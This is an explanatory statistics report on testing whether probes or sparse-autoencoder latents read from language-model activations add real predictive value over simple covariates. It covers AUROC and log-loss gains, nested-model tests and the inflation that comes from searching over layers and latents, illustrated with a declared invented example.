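# Statistical significance of small held-out gains from internal features after a search over layers and latents

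## Internal features, covariates and the search for the best one

To produce each word, a language model computes a very large number of intermediate values, called activations. Researchers who run the model themselves can record these activations and train a small classifier on them. Such classifiers predict, better than chance, whether an answer is wrong, or whether the model will solve a problem it has not yet begun to answer. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used advance predictions of success to decide which of several models should handle each maths question, and matched the accuracy of the best single model at up to 70% lower cost.

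Wrong answers can also be predicted without looking inside the model. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, starts from two such predictors, solution length and model confidence. Solutions are wrong more often when they are long or when the model gave low probability to the tokens it produced. Hard questions also get more wrong answers, and a rough measure of difficulty is often available. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, describe the practitioner's question as "whether reading activations is worth the access it requires".

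From here on, *covariates* are observable measures, such as length, token confidence and question difficulty, that need no access to activations. The *baseline* is a predictive model fitted on the covariates alone. An *internal feature* is any quantity read from the activations. To measure what an internal feature adds, a researcher fits a second model on the covariates and the feature together. The *held-out gain* is the difference in performance between this model and the baseline on data used to fit neither.

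### Where internal features come from

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. For each token, a layer computes a result from that token's vector and the vectors of earlier tokens, then adds the result to that token's vector. The running total is the *residual stream*, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines as the sum of the outputs of all previous layers and the original embedding, the vector the token started with. "The activation at layer 18" usually means this total after layer 18, which researchers also call the hidden state. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the main model that Mishra and colleagues studied, has 28 layers and 3,584 numbers in the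 residual stream at every token.

A researcher must also pick a *token position*, the place in the text to read the vector from. The last token of the question is a common choice, because its vector is available before the model answers. Other researchers read the vector at the end of the answer, or average the vectors across all of the answer's tokens.

A *probe* is a small classifier that turns an activation into a prediction. It is usually a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates into a probability. The probe outputs one number per answer, so a researcher can add it to the baseline as another column next to length and confidence.

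Internal features can also come from a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a separate network that rewrites an activation *x* as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, from which a decoder can approximately rebuild *x*. The rewriting step is *f*(*x*) = σ(*Wx* + *b*), where training sets the matrix *W* and the vector *b*, and σ outputs zero for most entries. Researchers hope that each entry corresponds to something a person could name. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, call the directions that an SAE learns "latents", to distinguish them from the concepts that the model itself may represent. Here a *latent* is the number attached to one such direction, or one coordinate of *f*(*x*). SAEs in the Gemma Scope collection range from 16,384 latents to about a million. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) uses SAEs with about 16,000 and 262,000 latents from the successor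 collection for the Gemma 3 models.

There are many internal features to choose from, and theory gives little help with the choice. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) compared hallucination probes at two token positions and found that the best layer varied with the model, the dataset and the evaluation setup. At one of those positions, the median best layer was 58% of the way through the network on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 83% on MedQA, a set of medical questions. Researchers therefore search over the options. Lugoloobi and colleagues, for example, varied the layer, the token position and the strength of the penalty on large probe weights. Each internal feature tried in such a search is a *candidate*.

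### Scoring a prediction

The most common score in this literature is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a predictor of errors, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, chose AUROC because it can be used to evaluate a probe without setting a threshold for flagging answers.

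AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. *Log loss* also depends on the probabilities themselves, and it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. It is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the predictor gave to what happened, so lower is better. If a predictor gives an answer a 90% chance of being wrong, its loss on that answer is 0.11 if the answer is wrong and 2.30 if it is right.

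Either score means little on the data used for fitting. Mishra and colleagues had 135 groups of physics problems and 3,584 numbers per activation. With so many more weights than examples, a probe with unconstrained weights could separate its training examples perfectly even if the activations held no signal. Researchers therefore score probes on *held-out data*, rows not used for fitting. When data are scarce, they use *cross-validation*. They split the data into, say, five folds, fit on four, score the fifth, and rotate until every row has a score from a model that wasn't fitted to it.

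A held-out score is an estimate from a finite sample. Its *standard error* is the standard deviation of that estimate across many repeats of the study with fresh samples of the same size. A *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as large as the observed one if a null hypothesis, such as a real gain of zero, were true. A one-sided p-value counts only results that favour the internal feature.

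### The running example

The following study is invented, and the rest of the report uses the same numbers. A team samples four answers from a language model to each of 500 questions and marks each answer right or wrong. It fits a baseline on answer length, token confidence and question difficulty. Then, at each of four token positions in every layer, it trains a probe, adds the probe's score to the baseline and records the AUROC on held-out answers. It reports the layer and position with the highest AUROC on those same held-out answers. In a second version of the study, the team uses the same data and baseline but searches through the latents of one SAE, adding them to the baseline one at a time. The best latent happens to give the same result as the best probe.

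| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Answers | 2,000, to 500 questions |
| AUROC of the baseline | 0.750 |
| AUROC with the best candidate added | 0.765 |
| Held-out gain | 0.015 |
| Standard error of the paired gain | 0.006 |
| Candidates, first version | 32 layers × 4 token positions = 128 |
| Candidates, second version | 16,384 latents |

Out of 1,000 random pairs of one wrong and one right answer, the baseline orders 750 correctly and the larger model 765. The gain is *paired* because both models score the same answers. An unusually easy batch of answers would raise both AUROCs, and much of that shared increase cancels in the difference, so the standard error of a paired gain is often well below that of either AUROC alone.

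An AUROC improvement of 0.015 is realistic. Over baselines that make good use of easily computed signals, real gains range from thousandths to several hundredths. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) reports gains from 0.0016 to 0.0596 across two models and two tasks.

Taken alone, the gain would be reported as statistically significant in many papers. Dividing it by its standard error gives z = 0.015 / 0.006 = 2.5. If the true gain were zero and the estimate followed a normal distribution, a value at least that high would occur about 6 times in 1,000, a one-sided p-value of about 0.006. The 95% interval runs from roughly 0.003 to 0.027.

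### Why the p-value cannot stand as it is

That calculation would be fine if the team had named a single feature before looking at any results, the standard error were trustworthy and the baseline fairly represented the simple alternatives. The example need not meet any of these conditions. What the gain measures, how uncertain it is and how the team chose the feature are separate problems, and fixing one may not fix the others. For example, a fresh test set would remove the effect of the search but would not fix a baseline that leaves out an important covariate.

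A gain is measured relative to a baseline, so a weak baseline produces a large gain. In Kirin's test on 1,164 logic questions, hidden states from the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning added 0.153 AUROC to a baseline that used only token log-probabilities. When Kirin added six facts about each question to the baseline, including the prompt's length and the number of steps the proof needs, the gain fell to 0.053, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109. Kirin also changed how the combined model handles the covariates, which may explain some of the fall, but the question features alone clearly predicted much of what the probe predicted. In the running example, if "question difficulty" is a crude three-point rating, the best candidate's gain of 0.015 could come from measuring difficulty more finely. That would be real predictive value, but it may not be what the team had hoped to find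 in the activations.

The standard error is also likely to be too low if its formula treats the rows as independent. Four answers to one question tend to succeed or fail together, since the question is easy or hard for all four, so the 2,000 answers usually carry less information than answers to 2,000 different questions would. Kirin, who also sampled four answers per question, computes intervals by resampling whole questions for this reason. The difference matters a lot when the gain is small. If the correct standard error were 0.009 instead of 0.006, z would drop to 1.67 and the p-value would rise to about 0.05, before any allowance for the search.

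Sample size matters at least as much. Mishra and colleagues found that hidden states raised the AUROC of their combined baseline from 0.705 to 0.772, but the 95% interval for that gain runs from −0.001 to 0.137, which implies a standard error of about 0.035. The gain in the running example is 0.015, less than a quarter as large, and a study of that size would have almost no chance of detecting it.

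The team searched 128 locations and reported the best one, rather than naming one in advance. If none of the 128 had any real value and each z-score followed a standard normal distribution, about 0.8 of them (128 × 0.0062) would still reach z = 2.5 on average. Finding one such candidate is therefore roughly what chance alone would produce. The same calculation gives about 102 for the 16,384 latents. This figure is rough because many latents are zero on nearly every answer and barely change the predictions, so their gains will not follow a normal curve, but it still shows that a single latent at z = 2.5 is very weak evidence. How far the best candidate's score overstates its true value depends on how many candidates there are and how similar they are. Neighbouring layers are very similar because each one only adds to the same running total.

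Published studies differ widely in how they handle the search for the best layer. Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, report the highest AUROC across layers and state that they chose the layer on the same scores, with no further holdout. Mishra and colleagues say that their layer 18 is the best of a 28-layer sweep and that their intervals are not adjusted for that selection. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports the AUROC of the best layer for each pair of model and dataset as its main result.

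Other researchers make the choice without using the evaluation data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) selects one of 32 layers by cross-validation on the training set, so that the choice cannot bias the evaluation sets. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) ranks layers the same way instead of using "oracle selection", in which a researcher identifies the best layer after the fact. Kantamneni and colleagues chose between methods on validation data. They explain that if they had built probes from a large set of SAEs and kept the one with the best test score, they could have fooled themselves into seeing an advantage. The temptation to do this grows with the number of SAEs available. Lieberum and colleagues count more than 400 SAEs in the main Gemma Scope release alone, with over 30 million latents in total, so a search through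 16,384 latents is small by comparison.

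## What a held-out gain measures and which null hypothesis it tests

The p-value of 0.006 in the running example is calculated on the assumption that the true gain is zero. Researchers may mean by this that the internal feature carries no information beyond the covariates, that no predictor could use its information to score better, or that the two models they fitted would do equally well on new answers. The distinction rarely matters when the gain is large, but with a gain of 0.015 it can determine whether the result counts as a finding.

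### The gain as a formula

Let *f* be the baseline's prediction for an answer and *g* the prediction of the larger model, which uses the covariates and the internal feature. Let *y* be 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. On the same held-out rows, with the sign arranged so that a positive number favours the larger model, the gain is

- for AUROC, the share of pairs of one wrong and one right answer that *g* orders correctly, minus the share that *f* orders correctly, with a tie counting as half;
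- for log loss, the average of ln(*q* / *p*), where *p* and *q* are the probabilities that *f* and *g* gave to what happened;
- for R², [Σ(*y* − *f*)² − Σ(*y* − *g*)²] / Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)², where *ȳ* is the overall error rate.

Gains in different metrics have different units. An AUROC gain is the increase in the share of correctly ordered pairs. A gain of 0.01 in log loss means that the larger model gave about 1% more probability to the observed outcomes, as a geometric average over the rows. A gain of 0.01 in R² means that the mean squared error fell by 1% of the outcome's variance.

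All three formulas compare two particular fitted models. In *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020) define a quantity that does not depend on any fitted model: the score of the best possible prediction function of all the features, minus the score of the best possible function that ignores the feature of interest. Unlike a held-out gain, this difference can't be negative, because the functions of all the features include those that ignore the feature of interest. Li and colleagues got a held-out gain of −0.0013 AUROC (95% interval −0.0039 to 0.0011) on one task when they read the hidden states with a logistic regression whose penalty sets many weights to zero.

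### Three null hypotheses

Write *C* for the covariates, *H* for the internal feature and *Y* for the outcome. "No gain" can then stand for any of these statements:

- *Conditional independence*: P(*Y* = 1 | *C*, *H*) = P(*Y* = 1 | *C*). Once the covariates are known, the internal feature does not change the probability of an error.
- *No gain for the best predictor*: the best possible function of *C* and *H* scores no higher than the best possible function of *C* alone.
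- *Equal fitted models*: the particular *f* and *g* that the team trained, frozen as they are, would have the same score on an unlimited supply of new answers.

For AUROC, conditional independence and "no gain for the best predictor" are the same hypothesis. Pepe, Kerr and colleagues (2013), in *Testing for improvement in prediction model performance*, prove that all the hypotheses of no improvement they consider reduce to conditional independence. Kerr's course slides, *SISCER 2023 Module 5* (2023), list several of the equivalent statements, including equal AUROCs and identical ROC curves. The equivalence also holds for log loss and R², because the best predictor under either score is the true error probability, and the expected score improves whenever the added features change that probability.

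An internal feature can be informative beyond the covariates without improving plain accuracy. Suppose the covariates put a group of answers at a 70% chance of being wrong, and the feature splits the group into halves at 60% and 80%. The best guess is still "wrong" for every answer in the group, so accuracy stays the same.

The equivalence also assumes that the predictor can be any function. Researchers usually fit something more restricted, such as a logistic regression with one weight per column, and then either hypothesis can be true while the other is false. If answers go wrong more often when a latent is either very low or very high, a single weight on that latent may capture nothing, so a real dependence produces no gain. The more dangerous case is a real gain when conditional independence holds. Suppose the risk of error rises slowly with answer length at first and then steeply, while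 the baseline has only a linear term for length. An activation that tracks the square of the length will improve the predictions, although it contains no information beyond length. A team can guard against this by adding curved terms and interactions to the baseline before adding any internal features. Kerr's slides cite similar advice from the medical literature, that researchers should judge a new marker by what it adds to a model they have already optimized.

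"Equal fitted models" is a different hypothesis because it depends on which training rows the team happened to have. Chen, Samuelson and colleagues (2013), in *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers*, distinguish the ideal AUROC, which a model would reach with unlimited training data, from the AUROC of a model trained on one finite dataset and then fixed. Hypotheses about the two converge as the training set grows. With a finite training set, an informative feature may not help because the model estimates its weight too poorly, and a useless feature makes the model worse.

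The hypothesis a team should test depends on what it wants to claim. If the claim is that activations contain information about errors that length, confidence and difficulty do not, the null hypothesis is that errors are independent of the activations given those three variables. The claim that an error detector works better with activations than without is about two fitted models, and anyone deciding whether to install the detector needs only this second claim.

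### What useless features cost

The harm from useless features is easiest to calculate for least squares. Suppose the outcome equals a weighted sum of *p* predictors plus noise with variance σ², and a team estimates the weights from *n* training rows. Let *X* be the matrix of those rows. The estimated weights miss the true ones by a random amount with covariance σ²(*X*ᵀ*X*)⁻¹. On a new row *x*, the expected squared error is therefore

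σ² + σ² · E[*x*ᵀ(*X*ᵀ*X*)⁻¹*x*].

When *n* is much larger than *p*, the matrix *X*ᵀ*X* is close to *n* times the average of *xx*ᵀ, and the expectation is about *p*/*n*, so the expected test error is about σ²(1 + *p*/*n*). Adding *k* features whose true weights are all zero gives the model *p* + *k* weights to estimate. This raises the expected test error by about σ²*k*/*n*, to about σ²(1 + (*p* + *k*)/*n*).

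So under conditional independence, the expected held-out gain is slightly negative. With 1,600 training rows, adding one useless column increases the expected held-out squared error by about 0.06% of the noise variance, and adding 100 increases it by about 6%. This approximation fails for the 3,584 coordinates of a whole activation vector because there are more weights than rows. Penalizing large weights reduces the added error, which is one reason researchers nearly always use a penalty when they fit probes on whole vectors.

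Adding a probe's score instead of the vector makes *k* equal to 1, but only if the probe was not trained on the rows it scores. A probe's scores are much more accurate on its own training rows than on new rows, so a combined model trained on those scores will give them too much weight. Li and colleagues avoid this by training the combined model on cross-fitted scores, where each row's score comes from a probe that was not trained on that row.

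The cost can be large compared with the standard error of the gain. For most rows, the change in squared error from *f* to *g* is close to 2(*y* − *f*)(*g* − *f*). With *k* useless features the typical size of *g* − *f* is σ√(*k*/*n*), so the average over *m* test rows has a standard error of about 2σ²√(*k*/(*nm*)). Dividing the expected gain by this standard error gives

−½ √(*km*/*n*).

An ordinary z-test assumes that this number is zero. With 1,600 training rows and 400 test rows, it is −0.25 for one useless column, which hardly matters, but −2.5 for 100 useless columns. A wide block of activations must contain enough useful information to offset this before the measured gain reaches zero, so a gain of zero is weak evidence that the block contains none.

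Clark and West, two economists who compared forecasting models, proposed a correction in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models* (2007). For each test row they compute

(*y* − *f*)² − [(*y* − *g*)² − (*f* − *g*)²].

The term (*f* − *g*)² offsets the extra error in the larger model from estimating weights that may be zero. The researcher averages the adjusted differences, divides by their standard error and compares the result with the usual one-sided 5% cut-off of 1.645. Each adjusted difference simplifies to 2(*y* − *f*)(*g* − *f*), so the average is positive when the larger model's predictions tend to differ from the baseline's in the direction of the true outcome. If the internal features are useless and the baseline is right about the covariates, these differences in prediction are unrelated to the baseline's errors and the average is centred on zero.

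The Clark–West statistic therefore provides evidence about conditional independence, and it can be significant even when the held-out gain is negative. That would mean the features carry information that the model had too little data to use. The adjustment works on squared errors, so a team with right-or-wrong outcomes can apply it to predicted probabilities but not to AUROC. It also has the same problem with the straight-line baseline. If *f* misses a curved relationship between answer length and the outcome, an activation that tracks length can predict some of *f*'s errors, and the test will reject the null hypothesis.

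### DeLong's test for nested models

The usual test for a difference between two AUROCs comes from DeLong and colleagues (1988). It divides the difference by a standard error that accounts for both models having scored the same rows, then compares the ratio with a standard normal distribution. The baseline and the larger model are *nested* because the larger one contains all the baseline's predictors. The test gives badly wrong results when nested models are fitted and compared on the same data.

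According to Chen and colleagues, *Misuse of DeLong test to compare AUCs for nested models* (Demler, Pencina and D'Agostino, 2012) advises against using DeLong's test for the hypothesis of zero gain, and recommends using it for a confidence interval only after another test has shown that the new predictor is associated with the outcome. In *Comparing ROC Curves Derived From Regression Models*, Seshan, Gonen and Begg (2011) simulated outcomes and two markers, fitted logistic regressions with and without the second marker, and applied DeLong's test to the same rows. When the second marker was useless, the test was significant only about once in 5,000 runs, although a test at the 5% level should reject 250 times. In one setting the z-statistic had a mean of 0.35 and a variance of 0.23, while the test assumes a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

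A test that almost never gives a false positive also misses real effects. In one of the settings that Seshan and colleagues studied, with 500 rows and a moderately useful second marker, DeLong's test detected the marker 11% of the time. A Wald test, which divides the marker's fitted weight by its standard error, detected it 60% of the time. Seshan and colleagues trace the failure of DeLong's test to two causes. First, the fitted predictions for different rows are not independent, because they all depend on the same estimated weights. Second, fitting the regression sets the sign of the new marker's weight to suit the data, so the AUROC usually rises even when the marker is noise, whereas under the test's null hypothesis it would fall half the time.

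More data does not fix another problem. If the internal feature is useless, *f* and *g* approach the same function as the training set grows. The difference between their scores shrinks towards zero on every row, and so does the standard error, so the z-statistic becomes a ratio of two numbers that both approach zero. Michael, in *Inference on the Difference of AUCs Based on Fitted Values*, derives the limit when the same data are used to fit and compare the models. In the common cases he considers, the difference in AUROC shrinks in proportion to 1/*n* instead of the usual 1/√*n*, and its limiting distribution is a combination of products of normal variables, which is generally not normal. Williamson and colleagues find the same degeneracy for the best-predictor gain under any of their scores. They warn that a test based on the usual standard error may have either too many false positives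 or hardly any, depending on how the researcher fitted the models.

Their remedy is *sample splitting*, in which the researcher scores the larger model on one part of the data and the baseline on another. The two scores then vary independently, and their difference has a normal distribution even when the true gain is zero. But the scores are no longer paired on the same answers, which makes the difference less precise. In the running example, suppose the team scored the baseline on 1,000 answers and the larger model on the other 1,000, with about half the answers wrong. A standard approximation, which ignores the grouping by question, gives the difference a standard error of about 0.021 instead of 0.006, and z falls from 2.5 to 0.7. Few studies of small gains could still detect them after losing this much precision. Williamson and colleagues also describe a version, with the same splitting,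 that tests whether the gain exceeds a chosen threshold instead of zero, because a large enough sample makes even a negligible gain significant.

Held-out data remove the dependence between fitting and testing, but researchers disagree about whether this makes DeLong's test valid. Seshan and colleagues argue that it does not, based on simulations in which they trained both regressions on one sample and compared them on another. With 500 rows in each sample and a useless second marker, the test rejected in up to 9% of runs instead of 5%. With 10,000 training rows, it rejected in only 2–3% of runs in the same settings. They explain that the larger model ranks rows by the first marker plus some noise, and noise lowers the AUROC of any predictor that is better than chance. Chen and colleagues, who consider the test valid on held-out data, simulated the scores of two fixed models with equal true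 AUROCs 20,000 times in each setting and found that the false positive rate stayed close to 5%.

Both sets of simulations are right, because they concern different hypotheses. A useless feature makes the fitted larger model slightly worse than the baseline, so in the simulations of Seshan and colleagues the two fitted models were not equal and some rejections were correct. DeLong's test can be used for the null hypothesis of "equal fitted models" when the two scores stay fixed and the test rows are new and independent. A significantly positive result then indicates that *g* is better than *f*, but not that it beats the best possible use of the covariates. The running example does not meet these conditions, because its answers come in groups of four and the team used the test rows to choose the larger model.

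Some statisticians would skip the test on AUROC. Vickers, Cronin and Begg (2011), in *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers*, argue that requiring a significant weight and then a significant AUROC gain tests the same idea twice and loses power. Pepe and colleagues recommend testing only whether the new predictor is a risk factor once the baseline predictors are in the model, and then estimating the improvement in performance without testing it. This works well for a single latent chosen in advance, because a regression directly provides a standard error for its weight. It works less well for whole activation vectors, which have thousands of predictors. Chen and colleagues simulated 90 cases with 15 useful or useless markers already in the model, and even there the likelihood ratio test, a close relative of the Wald test, declared a useless sixteenth marker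 significant about 10% of the time at the 5% level. Permutation tests of conditional independence are an alternative, but they have their own difficulties.

### The text already determines the activations

The text a given language model has read determines its activations, up to rounding. So if *C* were the full text, conditional independence would hold automatically by the data-processing inequality, which states that processing a signal cannot increase the information it carries about something else. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel et al., 2020) makes this objection to probing. The objection is stronger for error prediction, because a question and its answer together usually determine whether the answer is right. A reader with unlimited computing power could therefore check the mathematics without using activations or covariates.

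The objection is correct, but it applies only to readers with unlimited computing power. An encrypted message contains all the information in the original, but a reader without the key can't use it. *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints* (Xu et al., 2020) defines information in a way that accounts for such limits. It fixes a family 𝒱 of allowed predictors, such as all logistic regressions, and defines H𝒱(*Y* | *C*) as the lowest expected log loss that any member of the family can reach when predicting *Y* from *C*. The usable information in a variable is the amount by which seeing it lowers this loss. Processing can increase usable information, because a computation may turn a pattern that the family can't detect into one that it can. A language model applies many layers of such computation to a maths question, and a logistic regression on the activations benefits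 from it.

In *Conditional probing* (2021), Hewitt and colleagues apply the idea to gains over a baseline. The quantity they estimate is

I𝒱(*H* → *Y* | *C*) = H𝒱(*Y* | *C*) − H𝒱(*Y* | *C*, *H*).

One probe is trained on the baseline's input together with the internal representation, and another on the baseline's input with zeros in place of the representation. With log loss as the score, the difference in their performance is the held-out gain, which estimates the value of the formula. Because both probes see the baseline's input, an internal feature that only repeats information from that input does not add to the gain.

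Hewitt and colleagues contrast this with what they call baselined probing, which trains one probe on the representation alone and another on the baseline's input alone, then subtracts the second score from the first. That difference can mislead when the two inputs carry different information. For example, Li and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on recalling identifiers from cybersecurity catalogues. Hidden states alone scored 0.9438 AUROC and the baseline scored 0.9889. The difference of −0.0451 suggests that the hidden states add nothing useful, but adding them to the baseline raised the score to 0.9905.

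Measuring usable information avoids the objection, but the result then depends on the chosen family of predictors. Li and colleagues found that adding the same hidden states to the same baseline on multiple-choice questions gave a gain of 0.0289 with a logistic regression but 0.0045 with a small neural network, and the interval for the smaller gain included zero. The neural network can represent more functions, so it should not have done worse with unlimited data, but 1,750 questions were probably too few for it to find a good one. A held-out gain depends on the activations, the family of predictors and the number of training rows, and a gain near zero can come from any of them.

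### AUROC near its ceiling

AUROC cannot exceed 1, so a strong baseline leaves little room for improvement. How far this compresses a gain depends on the score. Suppose half of all answers are wrong and the baseline's scores follow normal distributions with equal spread among wrong and right answers. If the two means lie *d* standard deviations apart, the AUROC is Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Now add an internal feature that is unrelated to the baseline's score within each group and averages 0.3 standard deviations higher among wrong answers. On its own this feature has an AUROC of 0.58. The best combination of the two has a separation of √(*d*² + 0.3²), and the same feature then has very different effects on a mediocre and an excellent baseline:

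| | Baseline AUROC 0.75 | Baseline AUROC 0.97 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC gain | 0.0102 | 0.0008 |
| Log loss of the baseline | 0.591 | 0.222 |
| Log-loss gain | 0.0090 | 0.0030 |
| Log-loss gain as a share of the baseline's loss | 1.5% | 1.3% |

With the better baseline, the AUROC gain falls to less than a tenth of its size and the log-loss gain falls to a third. The log-loss gain hardly changes as a share of the loss remaining under each baseline. By construction, the feature carries exactly the same evidence in both columns, but a researcher who looked only at AUROC might conclude that the better baseline had made it redundant.

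In Li and colleagues' results for Qwen, for example, hidden states added 0.0016 to the AUROC on the identifier task and 0.0289 on the multiple-choice questions, 18 times as much. But on the identifier task, the identity of the recalled identifier already gave an AUROC of 0.9826, and the full baseline left only 0.0111 to gain. Hidden states removed about 14% of the remaining ordering mistakes on that task and about 16% on the multiple-choice questions. The 95% interval for the smaller gain, 0.0006 to 0.0028, excludes zero because the standard error also shrinks near the ceiling.

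Log loss can also mislead, because a few confident mistakes may dominate it. If the larger model gives a probability of 0.001 to something that then happens, that row has a loss of 6.9 and raises the average over a test set of 2,000 answers by 0.0035, which is more than the whole log-loss gain in the right-hand column above. A larger model can therefore order answers better than the baseline and still have a worse log loss, because its probabilities are too extreme. Reporting both scores shows when this happens, provided the team decided beforehand which one its test would use.

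## How choosing the best candidate inflates a gain

Every held-out gain contains some random error, and a search for the largest gain tends to pick a candidate whose error is positive. The winner's measured gain is therefore too high on average, even if each candidate's gain would be an unbiased estimate on its own. *Selection optimism* is the winner's measured gain minus its gain on fresh data.

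### The best of many useless candidates

Suppose candidate *j* has a true gain δⱼ and a measured gain

*D*ⱼ = δⱼ + *s* · *Z*ⱼ,

where *s* is the standard error and *Z*ⱼ is random error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a team names one candidate in advance, its *Z* averages zero. The winner of a search is the candidate with the largest *D*, and large values of *D* tend to come with large values of *Z*. Selection optimism equals *s* times the winner's average *Z*.

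The calculation is simplest when all *m* candidates are useless, so that every δ is 0, and their errors are independent and normally distributed. The largest error is below *z* only if all *m* errors are, which has probability Φ(*z*)ᵐ. Differentiating gives the density of the largest error, and its expected value is

*c*(*m*) = ∫ *z* · *m* φ(*z*) Φ(*z*)ᵐ⁻¹ d*z*,

where φ is the normal density. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the integral for a value of any rank and recommends evaluating it numerically. *VST* (2026), a paper on the search for profitable trading strategies, uses an approximation that needs only the inverse of Φ:

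*c*(*m*) ≈ (1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/*m*) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(*m*e)), with γ ≈ 0.577 and e ≈ 2.718.

For 128 candidates the approximation gives 2.62 and the integral gives 2.59. With the running example's standard error of 0.006, the integral leads to these expected gains:

| Useless candidates | Expected largest error, in standard errors | Expected best gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 0.012 |
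| 128 | 2.59 | 0.016 |
| 16,384 | 3.97 | 0.024 |

The best of 128 useless locations would show an average gain of about 0.016, slightly more than the team's reported 0.015. The best gain would lie between 0.011 and 0.021 in 95% of such searches, compared with −0.012 to 0.012 for a single useless candidate chosen in advance. The best of 16,384 useless latents would average well above the reported gain. *Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting* (2022) describes a rule that Bailey and colleagues proposed for trading strategies: a best result should not count as significant if it is no larger than the expected maximum. The team's gain fails this test whether the search covered 128 locations or 16,384 latents.

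The expected maximum grows slowly, roughly as the square root of the logarithm of *m*. Going from 128 candidates to 16,384 raises it by about half, so even a small search produces much of the inflation. A team that tried one token position instead of four would have 32 candidates. If all were useless, the best would still show a gain of 0.012 on average.

### Similar layers and rarely active latents

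Errors at the 128 locations are correlated, because neighbouring layers hold similar vectors and probes trained on them tend to be wrong on the same answers. Suppose the errors of every pair of candidates have correlation ρ. Each error is then the sum of a part that all candidates share and a separate part with standard deviation *s* · √(1 − ρ). The shared part raises or lowers all the gains together, so it cannot affect which candidate has the largest gain, and the expected best gain is *s* · √(1 − ρ) · *c*(*m*). For 128 useless locations this is 0.011 at a correlation of 0.5 and 0.005 at 0.9.

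Real layers are less uniform than this, because adjacent layers have more in common than distant ones. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026) replaces *m* with an effective number of distinct candidates. If the 128 locations behaved like ten independent ones, the best gain would average 0.009 even if no location helped. *VST* treats 852 correlated portfolios as independent, so it describes the resulting benchmark as an upper bound.

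The calculation also assumes that the gains of useless candidates are centred on zero, but error in estimating the extra weight makes them slightly negative on average. Lowering every z-score by 0.25, as in the earlier least-squares example, would reduce the expected best gain among 128 candidates from 0.016 to 0.014.

More seriously, the calculation assumes that every useless candidate has the winner's standard error. If a model learns a weight close to zero for a useless candidate, its predictions barely differ from the baseline's, so the gain varies little. If the typical standard error among useless candidates were 0.003, the best gain of 128 would average 0.008, and chance would rarely produce a gain of 0.015. The 0.016 in the table is therefore a reason to distrust the reported gain, but it does not show that the gain is zero.

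A team that has recorded all 128 gains can check this. *VST* multiplies *c*(*m*) by the standard deviation of the results across candidates instead of by one candidate's standard error. This accounts for an error that all candidates share, since a shared error does not spread the gains apart. But if some candidates really are better than others, those differences add to the spread and make the benchmark too high.

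Latents need separate treatment because many of them are zero on nearly every answer. Suppose half of the 2,000 answers are wrong and a latent is active on ten of them. Those ten answers appear in about 1% of the pairs of a wrong and a right answer. If the baseline orders three-quarters of these pairs correctly, as it does overall, the latent can add at most 0.0025 to the AUROC, provided the weights on the covariates hardly change. By the same reasoning, a latent must be active on at least 60 answers to add 0.015. Many of the 16,384 latents may therefore be active too rarely to produce the largest gain, and 0.024 is too high an estimate of the largest gain from a useless latent.

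If the team instead ranks latents by z-score, a rarely active one can rank first. Suppose a latent is active on five held-out answers and raises the predicted chance of error by about the same amount on each. If all five are wrong, the log loss improves only slightly, but the improvement's z-score is about √5, or 2.2. Under a normal distribution, the chance of a z-score at least that high is 1.3%. If half of all answers are wrong and the five are independent, the real chance is 1 in 32, or 3.1%, and it is higher if several of the five answer the same question. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* similarly warns that when data has frequent extreme values, the normal approximation may understate how well the best useless candidate will score, especially when there are many candidates relative to the sample size. The approximation remained accurate in the paper's simulations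 of such data.

### Real gains that look too large

A search can find a feature that helps and still overstate how much it helps. Suppose one of the 128 locations has a true gain of 0.010, the other 127 have none, and all have independent errors with a standard error of 0.006. The search picks the useful location only about one time in five, because at least one useless location usually has a larger measured gain by chance. When the search picks the useful location, its measured gain averages 0.018, nearly twice the true value. With four times as many answers, the standard error would fall to 0.003, and the search would pick the useful location about three times in four, with an average measured gain of 0.011.

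If all 128 locations had the same true gain of 0.005, the largest measured gain would average about 0.021. The activations would be useful, but chance would determine which layer scored highest. A claim that the model represents its errors at layer 18 therefore needs more evidence than a curve that peaks there.

A stricter significance threshold increases the overestimate. If the team reports the location with a true gain of 0.010 only when its z-score reaches 2.5, the reported gains average 0.018. With a threshold of 3.4, roughly what a simple correction for 128 tests would require, they average 0.023, and the location passes only about 4% of the time. A corrected p-value can show that some gain exists, but the team needs other data to estimate its size.

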